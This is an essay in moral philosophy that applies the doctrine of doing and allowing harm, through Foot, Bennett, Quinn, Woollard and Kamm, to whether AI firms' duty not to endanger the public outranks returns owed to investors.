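# Doing harm, allowing harm, and whether AI firms' duties not to endanger the public outrank what they owe investors

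## The conflict between public safety and investors, and the argument for ranking safety first

In moral philosophy, doing harm means being the source of it, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it when one could have. Someone who pushes a person's head under water does harm, while someone who leaves a drowning person unaided, with a life preserver in reach, allows it. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, the claim that, other things equal, doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. The modern debate took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly around euthanasia, the killing of civilians in war and what rich people owe to the starving.

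The doctrine also bears on companies. Managers owe something to the investors whose money they use and to the people their products might injure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated both obligations when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) reports that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

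The word "balance" is loose because it gives a director no order of priority when interests conflict. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The doctrine of doing and allowing harm seems to offer a reason for putting the public's safety first.

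### An invented release case

Suppose a firm has finished a new model and can release it now or after six more months of safety work. Releasing it now would add $20 billion to the value of investors' shares, but it would also add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills one million people. These figures are invented, and no firm could estimate such a danger so precisely.

Both figures are differences between releasing the model now and releasing it after six months of work that would remove the extra danger. Most of the people who might die hold no shares in the firm, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. To isolate the conflict, the case leaves out how users would benefit from an earlier release and what rival firms would do during the delay, though either could matter a lot in practice. The added risk amounts to ten expected deaths, but whether expected deaths are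 the right way to weigh it is a separate question.

Real firms face roughly this kind of choice. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. A firm might hold a model back out of self-interest, since a disaster could ruin its investors along with everybody else. In the invented case, however, self-interest favors not waiting. Even if the event wiped out a firm worth $2 trillion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing that much is an average loss of $20 million, a thousandth of what investors gain. So if the firm ought to wait, it must be for the sake of the people it would endanger.

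### Doing, allowing and the kinds of duty

A person can do harm without intending to. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed that person, whereas someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune has allowed a death. A person can also do harm without being certain that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a poisoner who puts small doses in a victim's meals, with a 20 percent chance that the poison will not kill. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed them. So an AI firm cannot show that it would merely be allowing harm by pointing out that it wishes nobody ill, or that disaster is very unlikely.

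Philosophers disagree about whether enabling harm counts as doing harm, allowing it, or neither. Enabling harm means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm already on its way, as when someone pulls away the net beneath a person who has jumped from a burning building. The disagreement matters for AI because a released model may give dangerous people something they could not otherwise get.

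In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) explained the moral difference between doing and allowing harm by distinguishing negative duties not to do things to others, above all not to harm them, from positive duties to help or benefit them. She used the example of famine. Most people in rich countries let strangers abroad starve, and Foot thought there was surely something wrong with that, but she called it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes it from sending them poisoned food.

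Foot used "positive duty" broadly, to cover both charity and what parents owe their children. What parents owe their children is also a special duty, one owed to particular people because of a promise, a role or a relationship. Managers have a special duty too, the fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for those whose affairs or property they manage. Most members of the public have no such tie to the firm, but it still owes them the duty not to endanger, which is the duty not to expose others to an unjustified risk of serious harm. The duty is limited to unjustified risks because every car journey exposes somebody to some risk. The dispute is over whether a gain to investors is the kind of thing that can justify a risk of serious harm.

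### What it means for one duty to outrank another

One duty ranks above another if it takes much more to override the first. The American philosopher Frances Kamm illustrates this in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* with the example of a driver. The driver may have to take a very dangerous road if taking the easy one would mean running someone over. But if the dangerous road is the only way to reach a dying person, the danger may be reason enough not to go. A life is at stake in both cases and the driver faces the same danger, but the danger overrides only the duty to help. The same reasoning applies to money. Few people would blame a firm for declining to spend $20 billion on a rescue, but it does not follow that avoiding a $20 billion cost would excuse the firm for killing someone.

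A duty's rank in this sense is how hard it is to override, which is separate from how wrong it is to breach it. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine of doing and allowing as a claim about what people have rights against, and he illustrated the difference with house searches. People have a right that neither the police nor other citizens enter their homes without permission. The right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than one by a private citizen. Likewise, someone who ranks duties not to harm above duties to help can agree that letting a child drown for an inheritance is as bad as drowning the child for it.

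A higher-ranking duty need not be absolute either. Foot wrote that she was not arguing that one may never injure one person to help others, however much good it would do. In moral philosophy, a constraint is a bar on doing something to a person even when doing it would produce more good overall, and most philosophers who believe in constraints think that enough good can lift them. If the model in the release case were about to yield a vaccine during an epidemic, and a six-month delay would lead to a hundred thousand deaths, someone who accepts the ranking could favor release without contradiction. The ranking also applies only when the stakes are comparable. A driver may scrape a parked car to get a dying passenger to hospital, even though scraping the car does harm and getting the passenger there only gives help.

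### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for putting safety ahead of returns runs as follows.

(1) Duties not to do harm take more to override than duties to help.

(2) Releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards is, if harm results, doing harm.

(3) The extra force of duties not to do harm carries over to imposing a risk of harm.

(4) Investors' claims are either claims to a benefit or special duties of the firm, and special duties cannot license harming outsiders.

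(C) So the firm must forgo returns when it cannot otherwise avoid endangering the public.

The first premise restates the doctrine in terms of duties, and two of Foot's cases show how it applies when duties conflict. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where one man is working or a track where five are. He has a negative duty, a duty not to injure, to the one man and to the five. He cannot keep both duties, so he should do the least injury possible. In the second case, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The judge's duty not to injure the man conflicts with a duty to bring aid to the hostages, and Foot denied that he may reason as the driver does. According to the argument, the firm is in the judge's position because it can secure something for its investors only by endangering other people. If forgoing the $20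 billion counted as injuring the investors, the firm would be more like the driver, and what it should do would depend largely on the size of the two injuries.

Premise 2 concerns a release that ends in catastrophe, where the deaths are something the firm did and not merely something it failed to prevent. But the firm has to decide beforehand, and in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the catastrophe never happens. The argument therefore also needs premise 3, that whatever makes killing harder to justify than failing to save also makes exposing people to a risk of death harder to justify than failing to protect them from an equal risk.

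The fourth premise concerns what the firm owes its investors. If they have only a claim to a benefit, in the form of a larger return, then premise 1 already ranks that claim below the duty not to harm. But the firm may have promised them something, or its managers may be their fiduciaries. A special duty of this kind is stricter than a duty of charity, so it needs a separate answer. Foot argued that nobody may commit murder to bring food to their own starving children, and it is hard to think of a stricter duty of aid than the duty to feed them. Kamm suggests something similar about contracts. A bodyguard who will not make a certain effort to save a drowning employer does wrong, but she thinks it is a lesser wrong than refusing to make the same effort to avoid drowning a stranger.

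Shareholder primacy is the view that managers are the shareholders' agents and should run the company in their interest. In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, Santiago Mejia (2019) accepts this view for the sake of argument. Mejia argues that even then, fiduciary duties do not permit managers to do what would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. If it would be wrong for shareholders to release an AI model themselves, hiring a manager who owes them loyalty does not make the release acceptable.

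The argument must also show that $20 billion is not enough to override the firm's duty not to endanger the public. The premises establish that this duty takes more to override, but not how much more. Foot described merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, killing a number of innocent people. The merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, but Foot wrote that earning a living is clearly not an end that could justify those deaths. A defender of the argument will want to treat the firm's returns the same way. The parallel is imperfect, because the merchants knew the oil was poison, while the firm faces a remote chance of a far larger disaster.

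### Who would reject each premise

Premise 1 has the most opponents. Consequentialists, who hold that only the goodness of outcomes ultimately matters, reject it. So do the philosophers James Rachels, Michael Tooley, Jonathan Bennett and Shelly Kagan, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. Samuel Rickless classes removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, so he could resist premise 2 in cases where a release only removes a barrier to someone else's attack. Fiona Woollard could call premise 2 premature, since she argues that how the distinction applies to the designers of machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet.

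A critic could challenge premise 3 with an argument from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. They argue that almost anything a person does may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a stronger duty not to do harm would push everyone toward doing as little as possible. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Mejia cites for an amoral version of shareholder primacy, would reject premise 4 because they would deny that such moral limits apply to managers' dealings with outsiders at all. Milton Friedman, John Hasnas and Elaine Sternberg ask little more of business than that it obey the law, keep its contracts and avoid deception, theft and coercion, so they might reject premise 4 for a release that broke none of those rules.

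## How doing harm is told apart from allowing it

According to premise 2, a firm does harm if it releases a dangerous system without adequate safeguards and people die. To judge that premise, we need some idea of what makes something a case of doing harm rather than allowing it. The drowning cases are clear enough. Philosophers have proposed several tests for less obvious cases, but each test gives strange answers in some of them.

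Three short stories in Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) make the tests easier to compare. In each, a car on a slope goes over a cliff with a passenger inside. In Push, the car is standing still until John shoves it. In Stayback, the car is already rolling, and John could move a rock into its path but doesn't. In Kick, the car is rolling toward a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. Nearly everyone agrees that John kills the passenger in Push and lets the passenger die in Stayback, but Kick is harder to classify.

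### Four distinctions that are easy to mistake for this one

Doing harm is not the same as intending it. A driver can run someone over without knowing it, and an heir who lets a child drown for the inheritance intends the death but only allows it.

The difference also does not depend on how hard the harm is to avoid. Refraining from killing is usually easier than saving a life, but not always. Throwing a life preserver takes a moment, while a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. So the $20 billion that waiting would cost in the release case does not determine whether the firm does harm or allows it, though it may affect whether the firm has an excuse.

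Probability doesn't separate doing harm from allowing it either. If only one person can water a plant, that person makes its death certain by not watering it, but only allows it to die. In a pair of cases from Bennett, opening a gate at a railway crossing raises someone's chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10 percent, and withholding a medicine raises someone's chance of dying within the week by the same amount. If the person dies, Bennett would not say "killed" in the railway case or "let die" in the medicine case, because low odds make both descriptions less apt.

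Finally, whether someone did harm or allowed it is a separate question from whether they are to blame. Killing in self-defense can be blameless, and parents who let their children starve do something appalling. If "doing harm" meant the worse way of being involved in a harm, the doctrine of doing and allowing would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. People do mix the two questions, though. Bennett observes that whether we say someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was their job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral views of an act affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks an AI firm is reckless may therefore be quick to say that it did harm.

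The difference between doing harm and allowing it is hard to explain by saying that only the person who does harm causes it. On one widely held theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If a plant would have lived had its owner watered it, then by this theory the owner's failure to water it caused its death, even though the owner only allowed it to die.

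### Would it have happened without the agent?

Another approach is to consider whether the harm would have happened without the agent. Woollard discusses several tests of this kind in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. The simplest comes from Shelly Kagan, who asks whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. By this test, John does harm in Push, because the car would have stayed where it was without him. He only allows harm in Stayback, because the car would have gone over the cliff anyway. Kagan criticizes the distinction between doing and allowing, and he considers tests like this one to show that they fail.

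In his counterexample, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, who is now king. The new king refuses and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By the existence test, the new king has therefore killed his brother, when in fact he has only let him die.

In another of Kagan's cases, a king saves his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. She is better off than she would have been without him, but he has still stabbed her. Woollard (2008) concludes in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* that a test must be applied to the particular harm, not to the victim's overall welfare. This change resolves the queen's case but not the starving brother's.

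Another test is whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had been somewhere else. This gives the right answer in the case of the brothers, since the younger one would starve even if the king were away. But in *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett imagines a version of Stayback in which someone set the car rolling only because he saw John standing there. Nobody would have died if John had been elsewhere, so the test would count him as doing harm, even though he only stood there and failed to move a rock.

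In Alan Donagan's version of the test, the agent is still present but has no power to act. On his view, a person allows a harm if it would have happened anyway in the course of nature. Bennett takes this to mean that the harm would have come about even if the person had exercised no agency at all, as if asleep or on autopilot. The younger brother would still have starved and the fool's car would still have rolled, so Donagan's test correctly counts both as cases of allowing harm.

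Donagan's test runs into trouble with involuntary movements. Suppose John is standing behind the parked car in Push when he feels a muscular spasm coming on that will make his body shove it. He could suppress the spasm, but he lets it happen and the car goes over the cliff. Since the car would have gone over even if John had not exercised his agency, the test makes this a case of allowing. Bennett suspects that few people would be comfortable with that description. The test also errs in the other direction. If John is about to have a spasm in Stayback that would knock the rock into the car's path, and he holds himself still, the test implies that he sent the car over the cliff.

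Bennett apologizes for using examples about twitches and spasms on so serious a subject, but he needs them because Donagan's test agrees with ordinary judgment in almost every other case. One large exception is when a second killer is standing by, so that the victim would have died anyway. Kagan considers a last refinement, which asks whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had reacted differently. But someone who watches Maude drown could have reacted differently by pulling her out, so this test would count every case of allowing harm as doing harm.

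### Foot's sequences

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from what actually happened instead of what would have happened. People think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, as a coroner does when ruling on a cause of death, so one can ask who started that sequence. If I put poison in your drink, I started the sequence that killed you, and Foot calls me "the agent" of your death. Ordinarily I am not the agent if I fail to save you from an accident or a disease.

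Foot distinguishes four ways a person can be related to a harmful sequence of events. Initiating the sequence, or sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped, counts as doing harm. Forbearing to prevent it and enabling it both count as allowing harm. Someone forbears if, for example, he sees another person walking into a trap and gives no warning. Someone enables a sequence by removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as pulling out a plug lets water flow. Foot's examples of enabling include giving someone money and so allowing him to get back on his feet, which suggests that she meant "obstacle" broadly.

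Two rescue cases illustrate the distinction. In the first, rescuers in a jeep are racing to save five people from the tide and have to leave behind one person who is in danger from something else. In the second, one person is trapped on the narrow road to the shore, in no danger except from the jeep, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. If the rescuers drive on, one person dies and five live in both cases, but they let a sequence already under way run its course in the first case and start one in the second.

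Foot at first wrote as if doing harm always meant starting the fatal sequence of events. Woollard uses an example to show why that is too narrow. A rock is rolling down a tunnel toward a fork, where one branch is empty and a person is trapped in the other. Jones reaches in and pushes the rock toward the trapped person. He didn't start the rock rolling, and it might have gone that way without him, but he plainly does harm. Foot later included people who keep a sequence going, and said that they start a new stage of it.

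Quinn, who criticized both Foot and Bennett, objected with a story about a furnace. A man has always lit his elderly neighbor's furnace before the fuel runs out, though he never promised to. One day he has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbor freezes to death. The man has allowed the death, but it is odd to say that a fatal sequence was already under way when he left, because until then the neighbor was safe. Samuel Rickless replies that the cold weather and the neighbor's frailty were a threat all along, which the man had been holding off.

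Woollard thinks that Rickless is right about the case but that his reply is too quick. In her view, the distinction depends on whether your conduct is part of the sequence leading to harm or only a condition for its continuing, not on timing. If you drive past someone stuck below a boulder, you allow their death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts rolling an hour later. She admits that this leaves open what makes something part of a sequence, which Foot never explained. One could stipulate that failures to help are never part of one, but then, as Quinn pointed out, the distinction would depend entirely on the notion of inaction.

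Foot didn't expect to distinguish doing harm from allowing it in every case. She mentions an old lawyers' puzzle about a man crossing a desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine. Nobody can pick out a single sequence of events that leads to his death. Foot thought that being the agent of a harm might be a vague notion in borderline cases because moral judgments about those cases are uncertain too.

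### Quinn's most direct contribution

Quinn based his own account on action and inaction. A person's conduct may contribute to a harm in several ways, and Quinn looks for the contribution that explains the harm most directly. The person does harm if that contribution is an action and allows harm if it is an inaction. The rescuers who drive past the single person on their way to the five are acting, but their driving explains his death only by explaining why they didn't save him. Their most direct contribution is the failure to save him, so they allow his death.

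Quinn also thinks that you can sometimes kill someone by doing nothing. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to get where you are going. Quinn thinks that you kill the person on the track, because the train's movement serves your purpose and so counts as your action. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not mind if somebody else stopped it, your failure to stop it would not be a killing.

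So if two passengers both sit still, one may have killed and the other not, because only the first wanted the train to make the movement that killed someone. Neither has to want anyone dead. But this makes the distinction between doing and allowing harm depend partly on the agent's purposes, when it was supposed to be separate from what the agent intends. It also will not persuade people who feel that both passengers let the person die.

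Bennett has a more basic objection to Quinn's account. Quinn says that a person allows harm when it happens because the person did not perform some kind of action. But if leaving the car alone is a kind of action, then the car in Push goes over the cliff because John did not leave it alone, so Quinn's account implies that John allowed the crash. Quinn would obviously deny that leaving a car alone is the relevant kind of action, but Bennett says he must explain why. The explanation can't be that a person who allows harm is idle, since John might be making a daisy chain while he allows the crash in Stayback.

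### Bennett's possible movements

Bennett had already tried to explain this himself. He looks for the least informative fact about a person's conduct that, together with the facts about the surroundings, guarantees the result. In Stayback, that fact is that John doesn't put the rock in the car's path. The fact that he turned and walked away would also guarantee the crash, but it is more informative than necessary. In Push, no list of things John didn't do is enough to guarantee the result, so the fact must be that he pushed the car hard enough to start it moving. A person allows the result if the least informative fact is negative and brings it about if that fact is positive.

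Bennett still has to say what makes a fact negative, and he doesn't want the answer to depend on whether a sentence contains the word "not". He imagines a square that represents every way John could have moved at that moment, including keeping still. A line across the square separates the movements that would have led to the crash from those that would not. In Push, the crash side is a sliver, because nearly anything other than a shove would have left the car where it was, while in Stayback it is nearly the whole square. A fact is negative if it covers nearly the whole square, so that learning it rules out very little.

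Each side contains infinitely many possible movements, so the two can't be compared by counting. Bennett instead gives equal areas to equally specific descriptions of movement. For every way of getting the rock into the car's path, there is an equally specific movement that just misses, such as a swing of the foot at a slightly wrong angle. These near misses alone take up as much of the square as the successful rescues. The crash side also includes countless movements that are nothing like a rescue, so it is far larger. When neither side is much larger than the other, the test is inconclusive.

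Quinn objected to Bennett's test with two cases. In one, Henry is in a room full of floating dust. Unless he moves, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry lets Bill die by staying still, but nearly everything else he could do would save Bill, so by Bennett's test he kills Bill. In the other case, a motion detector sets off the explosion if Henry moves at all. If he waves an arm, he surely kills Bill. But nearly every other movement would also have set off the explosion, so by Bennett's test he only allows Bill's death. Quinn adds that Henry may stay still among the dust if that is the only way to save five other people, but may not set off the motion detector to save five.

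Bennett did not change his view. Staying still is normally one of a huge number of ways to get the same result, and cases in which it is almost the only way have to be contrived. He thinks people therefore associate stillness with allowing and carry the association over to cases where it doesn't belong. He also asks what they would say if Henry wanted the explosion and had to strain to keep still despite a terrible itch. That does sound more like doing something. But Donagan's test gives the same verdict in that case, since Henry would have moved without the effort, and Bennett concedes that his own test is less persuasive by itself.

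A better example for him is a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. She can breathe if he moves at all and suffocates if he stays still. The man surely kills her by staying where he is, so stillness can be a way of doing harm. It doesn't follow that Henry kills Bill in the dust example, because the man's weight suffocates the woman, while nothing about Henry's body acts on Bill.

Bennett eventually concluded that he and Donagan "somehow share the truth", because people speak confidently of doing or allowing only when both tests give the same answer. This doesn't help with cases where the tests disagree, though it may well describe how people talk. Bennett himself saw no moral importance in how many other movements would have had the same result.

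### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and tries to define what makes something part of one. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015) reviews the book that sets out her mature account. Substantial facts "tell us of some change or addition to the world". Positive facts are substantial, but negative facts normally aren't, unless they go against what people ordinarily take for granted. A person does harm if an unbroken sequence of substantial facts connects their behavior to a harmful effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as the victim's body. If the only connection includes a fact that isn't substantial, the person allows harm.

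In Push, John shoves the car and it rolls over the edge, so every link in the sequence is a positive fact. In Stayback, John is linked to the crash by the facts that he moved no rock and that no rock was in the way, and people don't take it for granted that a rock will be there. What people take for granted matters in cases like Foot's actor who fails to turn up for a performance. Foot said the actor spoils the performance and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. Audiences expect actors to appear, so his absence counts as substantial and he does harm. Similarly, a man who puts on an oxygen mask and sucks the oxygen out of someone else's house kills the person inside, although the death results from an absence of oxygen.

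Blair thinks this makes too much depend on what is normal. Certain bombs use up the oxygen in the air around them. In a war zone where they have gone off for years, a lack of oxygen surprises nobody, so this view wrongly implies that someone who detonates one and suffocates people only allows their deaths.

Blair also varies Push so that the rolling car sets off a landslide, which sweeps away a rock that would have stopped it. The missing rock breaks the chain of substantial facts, but John obviously still kills the passenger. Woollard answered that if somebody else had removed the rock, the death would still have depended on John's push, so the rock's absence isn't his only connection to the death. Blair replies with an ordinary stabbing, in which the victim dies because blood stops reaching the brain, which is an absence. If the blood had stopped for some other reason, the death would not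 have depended on the stabbing. Woollard could say that her account makes an exception for barriers to harm that belong to the victim, as a person's blood does. She can't say that about the air in the war zone, so the bomb is the more serious problem for her.

### The three cars compared

All six accounts give the expected answers, that John does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback, but for different reasons. In Push, the car would have stayed put if John had never existed (Kagan's test) or had not exercised his agency (Donagan's). John starts the fatal sequence, as Foot's account requires, and his most direct contribution is an action, as Quinn's requires. Few of his other possible movements would have led to the crash, so he does harm by Bennett's test. An unbroken chain of positive facts connects his push to the crash, so he also does harm on Woollard's account. In Stayback, each of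 these points is reversed.

The tests disagree about Kick, which of the three cases is most like releasing a model that only removes an obstacle for an attacker. The rock would have stopped the car if John had never existed or had been asleep on his feet. His most direct contribution is a kick, and most of his other possible movements would have left the rock in place. So John does harm by the tests of Kagan, Donagan, Quinn and Bennett, although Quinn thought some cases of withdrawing help might need special treatment. On Foot's account, as most readers understand it, John allows the passenger to die, because he removes an obstacle from a sequence he didn't start.

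John kicks away a rock that would have stopped a rolling car, and the passenger dies. Bennett grants that it is perfectly normal to say John "allows" the car to roll on, and he treats this as evidence that the word "allow" is a poor guide to the distinction. Foot built her account on the same usage. For Woollard, whether John kills the passenger or allows the death depends on whose rock it is. John allows the death if the rock merely happened to be lying there, but he kills the passenger if the passenger had put it there as a safeguard against such an accident.

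## Why duties not to harm might be stronger than duties to help

Even if John does harm when he shoves the parked car and only allows it when he leaves the rolling car alone, it doesn't follow that shoving the car is harder to justify. Bennett thought he had found the real difference between the two cases, and he saw no moral importance in it. Anyone who relies on premise 1, that duties not to do harm take more to override than duties to help, therefore needs to explain why the difference matters. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which have different implications when the good weighed against the harm is money.

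### Foot on interference and aid

Foot wrote that the difference between doing harm and allowing it "cannot be a magical difference", and that it satisfies nobody to hear that it is an ultimate moral fact. She explained it by tracing negative duties to rights to non-interference, which cover our property as well as our lives, and positive duties to rights to goods or services. Either kind of right can give way in an emergency, as when people destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading. But Foot thought it typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services.

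On her account, interfering with someone means breaking into an existing sequence of events and starting a new one, and starting a harmful sequence is a way of doing harm. Someone who lets a harmful sequence run its course usually violates, at most, a right to goods or services. So if rights to non-interference are harder to override than rights to goods or services, doing harm is usually harder to justify than allowing it.

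The judge who frames an innocent man would therefore violate a right to non-interference to protect what is at most a right to aid, while the people on both of the tram driver's tracks have a right to non-interference. Foot considered whether the judge's plan is appalling only because it corrupts the courts, but she thought people would still be horrified if a private individual killed an innocent person and passed him off as the criminal. She also rejected the explanation that the cases differ because the judge intends a death while the driver only foresees one.

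Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged Foot's view by replacing the driver with a bystander who can switch the tram to the other track. The bystander kills nobody if he does nothing, so he is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, just like the judge. Yet most people think he may switch the tram. Foot replied that the bystander diverts a fatal sequence rather than starting one. She argued that we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood toward an area where fewer would drown. Kamm's response, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it wouldn't matter what the bystander did, but clearly he must leave the tram alone.

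Foot's exception doesn't cover a firm that releases a dangerous model to raise its share price, because the firm isn't diverting a danger that was already heading for its investors. The exception would more plausibly cover a firm that released a model to prevent a rival from releasing a more dangerous one, but the release case doesn't include rivals.

Investors' hopes for a larger return fall on the weaker side of Foot's distinction between rights to non-interference and rights to goods or services. She counts a claim based on a promise as a right to goods or services, so this would hold even if the firm had promised its investors the highest returns it could earn. She also observes that we would think it far worse to murder someone for the price of a nice winter coat than to withhold the same money from a famine charity. But rights to non-interference protect property as well as lives. If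 waiting took away money investors already had, Foot's distinction would not by itself favor the public.

Foot also doesn't explain why rights to non-interference are stronger. Liu points out in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that Foot supports this claim only with examples. Alastair Norcross suspects that this is circular. Perhaps we think the right not to be poisoned is stronger than the right to food only because we already believe that killing is worse than letting die.

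### Quinn on having a say over one's own body

Quinn offered a deeper argument, which runs roughly as follows.

(a) A person's body belongs to that person.

(b) Something belongs to a person only if their say over what others do to it can override other people's greater needs.

(c) If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, a person's say over their own body could never override other people's greater needs.

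(d) So killing is harder to justify than letting die.

To explain the third step, Quinn returns to the man trapped on the road, whom the rescuers must drive over to reach five others. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the rescuers could drive over him when the others would gain more than he would lose, and could not when he would lose more. His own wishes would make no difference in either case. Quinn concludes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the man's body would then seem "to belong to the human community".

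The man has a right not to be harmed without his consent. If harming him were wrong even with his consent, the right would give him no authority over his body. In the release case, the firm has no consent because nobody has asked the people at risk.

Quinn argues that it would be incoherent to give rights to aid priority over rights against harm. Both kinds of rights give people a say over what happens to them, but people's wishes about their own bodies can conflict. If Susan wants to marry Paul and Paul doesn't want to marry her, morality can't give priority to both wishes.

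The conclusion is only about how hard it is to defeat a right, as in Quinn's example of the police search. He thought blame depends far more on motive and expected harm.

Quinn's argument is about cases in which other people badly need something, and it is easier to apply when they only want a larger return. If my say over my body can override the needs of five drowning people, it can presumably override an investor's wish to be richer. Quinn's argument would still count against release if the investors promised to give the whole $20 billion to hospitals, where it would save far more than ten lives. But the argument's second step applies to anything a person owns, so it also protects investors' money from people who could put it to better use.

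### Howard-Snyder's objection and Woollard's reply

Frances Howard-Snyder objected, in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that Quinn hadn't identified anything that makes negative rights specially worth respecting. We could also divide rights into children's rights and adults' rights, or into rights over the upper and lower halves of the body, and give one group priority when they conflict. She thought the case for these seemingly arbitrary divisions was no worse than Quinn's. Quinn may have shown that people need some protection against being sacrificed for the greater good, but not that this protection should depend on the difference between doing and allowing harm.

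In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first version but may not push the boulder in the second, although his life is at stake in both.

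If Bob pushes the boulder, he imposes on Victor causally, because an unbroken sequence of substantial facts runs from his conduct to Victor's body. If morality required Bob to stop the boulder, Victor's need would impose on Bob, because Bob would have to use his car for Victor's benefit. Woollard calls this "normative imposition". She argues that nothing really belongs to a person without some protection against both kinds of imposition. My car isn't really mine if others may damage it whenever they need to, or if I must lend it out whenever that would do more good.

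She therefore answers Howard-Snyder that the doctrine of doing and allowing provides both of these protections. The ban on doing harm keeps other people from interfering with what is mine, and the permission to allow harm leaves me free to use it. A division between the upper and lower halves of the body would provide neither. Something can also belong to me without being protected against everything that might happen to it. If a rainstorm soaks me while you stand beside me with a spare umbrella, you haven't infringed my authority over my body.

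A critic could propose a kind of belonging that protects people equally against others harming them and others letting them come to harm. Woollard replies that each person's authority would then extend to everyone else's body, since others would have to use their bodies to protect that person's. Nobody would have the freedom to use their own body that belonging requires. She accepts that her argument assumes some things belong to people and would not persuade someone who denies this. But such a person would have to deny that even their own body belongs to them.

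On Woollard's account, making the firm wait does not seem to impose on investors, though they might object that it puts their property at the service of strangers. A ban on unsafe release only stops the firm from doing one thing with its model. A duty to spend six months on safety research purely for strangers' benefit would be an imposition of the kind she describes, but under the ban the firm has to do the research only if it wants to release the model.

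### Autonomy and the $1,000 investment

Other philosophers derive the priority of rights against harm from autonomy, people's authority to run their own lives. Walen (1995), in *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*, compares two people who each invest $1,000 in stocks. Purely by luck, one gains $500 and the other loses $500. The loser can't demand the winner's gain, because investing would make no sense if people couldn't keep what they made. Walen thinks the same is true of health and life. People face different risks in leading their own lives. Someone who meets with disaster has some claim to help, but it is much weaker than a claim to recover the loss at a luckier person's expense. If the two claims were equally strong, people would in effect be pooling their welfare.

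Walen compares claims to the same type of good, such as one person's life with another's, so his argument doesn't directly rank lives against money. But it does count against an investor who wants strangers to bear the danger of an investment. An investor who is allowed to keep the gains from good luck must also accept the bad luck of having backed a model that isn't ready.

Kai Draper argues from autonomy that a right to aid typically restricts other people's freedom more than a right against harm does. A right to aid typically requires them to do one particular thing, which rules out every alternative, while a right against harm rules out only one thing. Liu doubts that this is enough, because Draper doesn't explain why the benefit of a right to aid can't make up for the burden. A duty to throw life preservers to drowning people burdens me, but I also benefit if others have to throw one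 to me.

Liu proposes that doing harm typically involves an additional evil. When a person is left to die, they lose their life and their authority over it. A killer causes both losses and also interferes unjustly with the victim's authority. To show that the interference is a separate evil, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a radio-like device that turns out to have no effect. The intended victim loses nothing, yet the neuroscientist has wronged them. Liu doesn't have to say whether autonomy matters more than well-being, because killing includes everything bad about letting die as well as the interference. But the argument will persuade only people who already think that interference is bad apart from what the victim loses.

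### Kamm on what people have independently of each other

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks duties not to harm are stricter simply because our duty not to make the world worse is stronger than our duty to make it better. Kamm agrees that duties not to harm are stricter but rejects this explanation. She argues that killing can be wrong even when it makes things better, since it would be wrong to kill a patient against her will even if death were in her interest. If an AI firm's duty were only not to make the world worse, the firm could claim to have kept it whenever a release did more good than harm, whoever suffered the harm.

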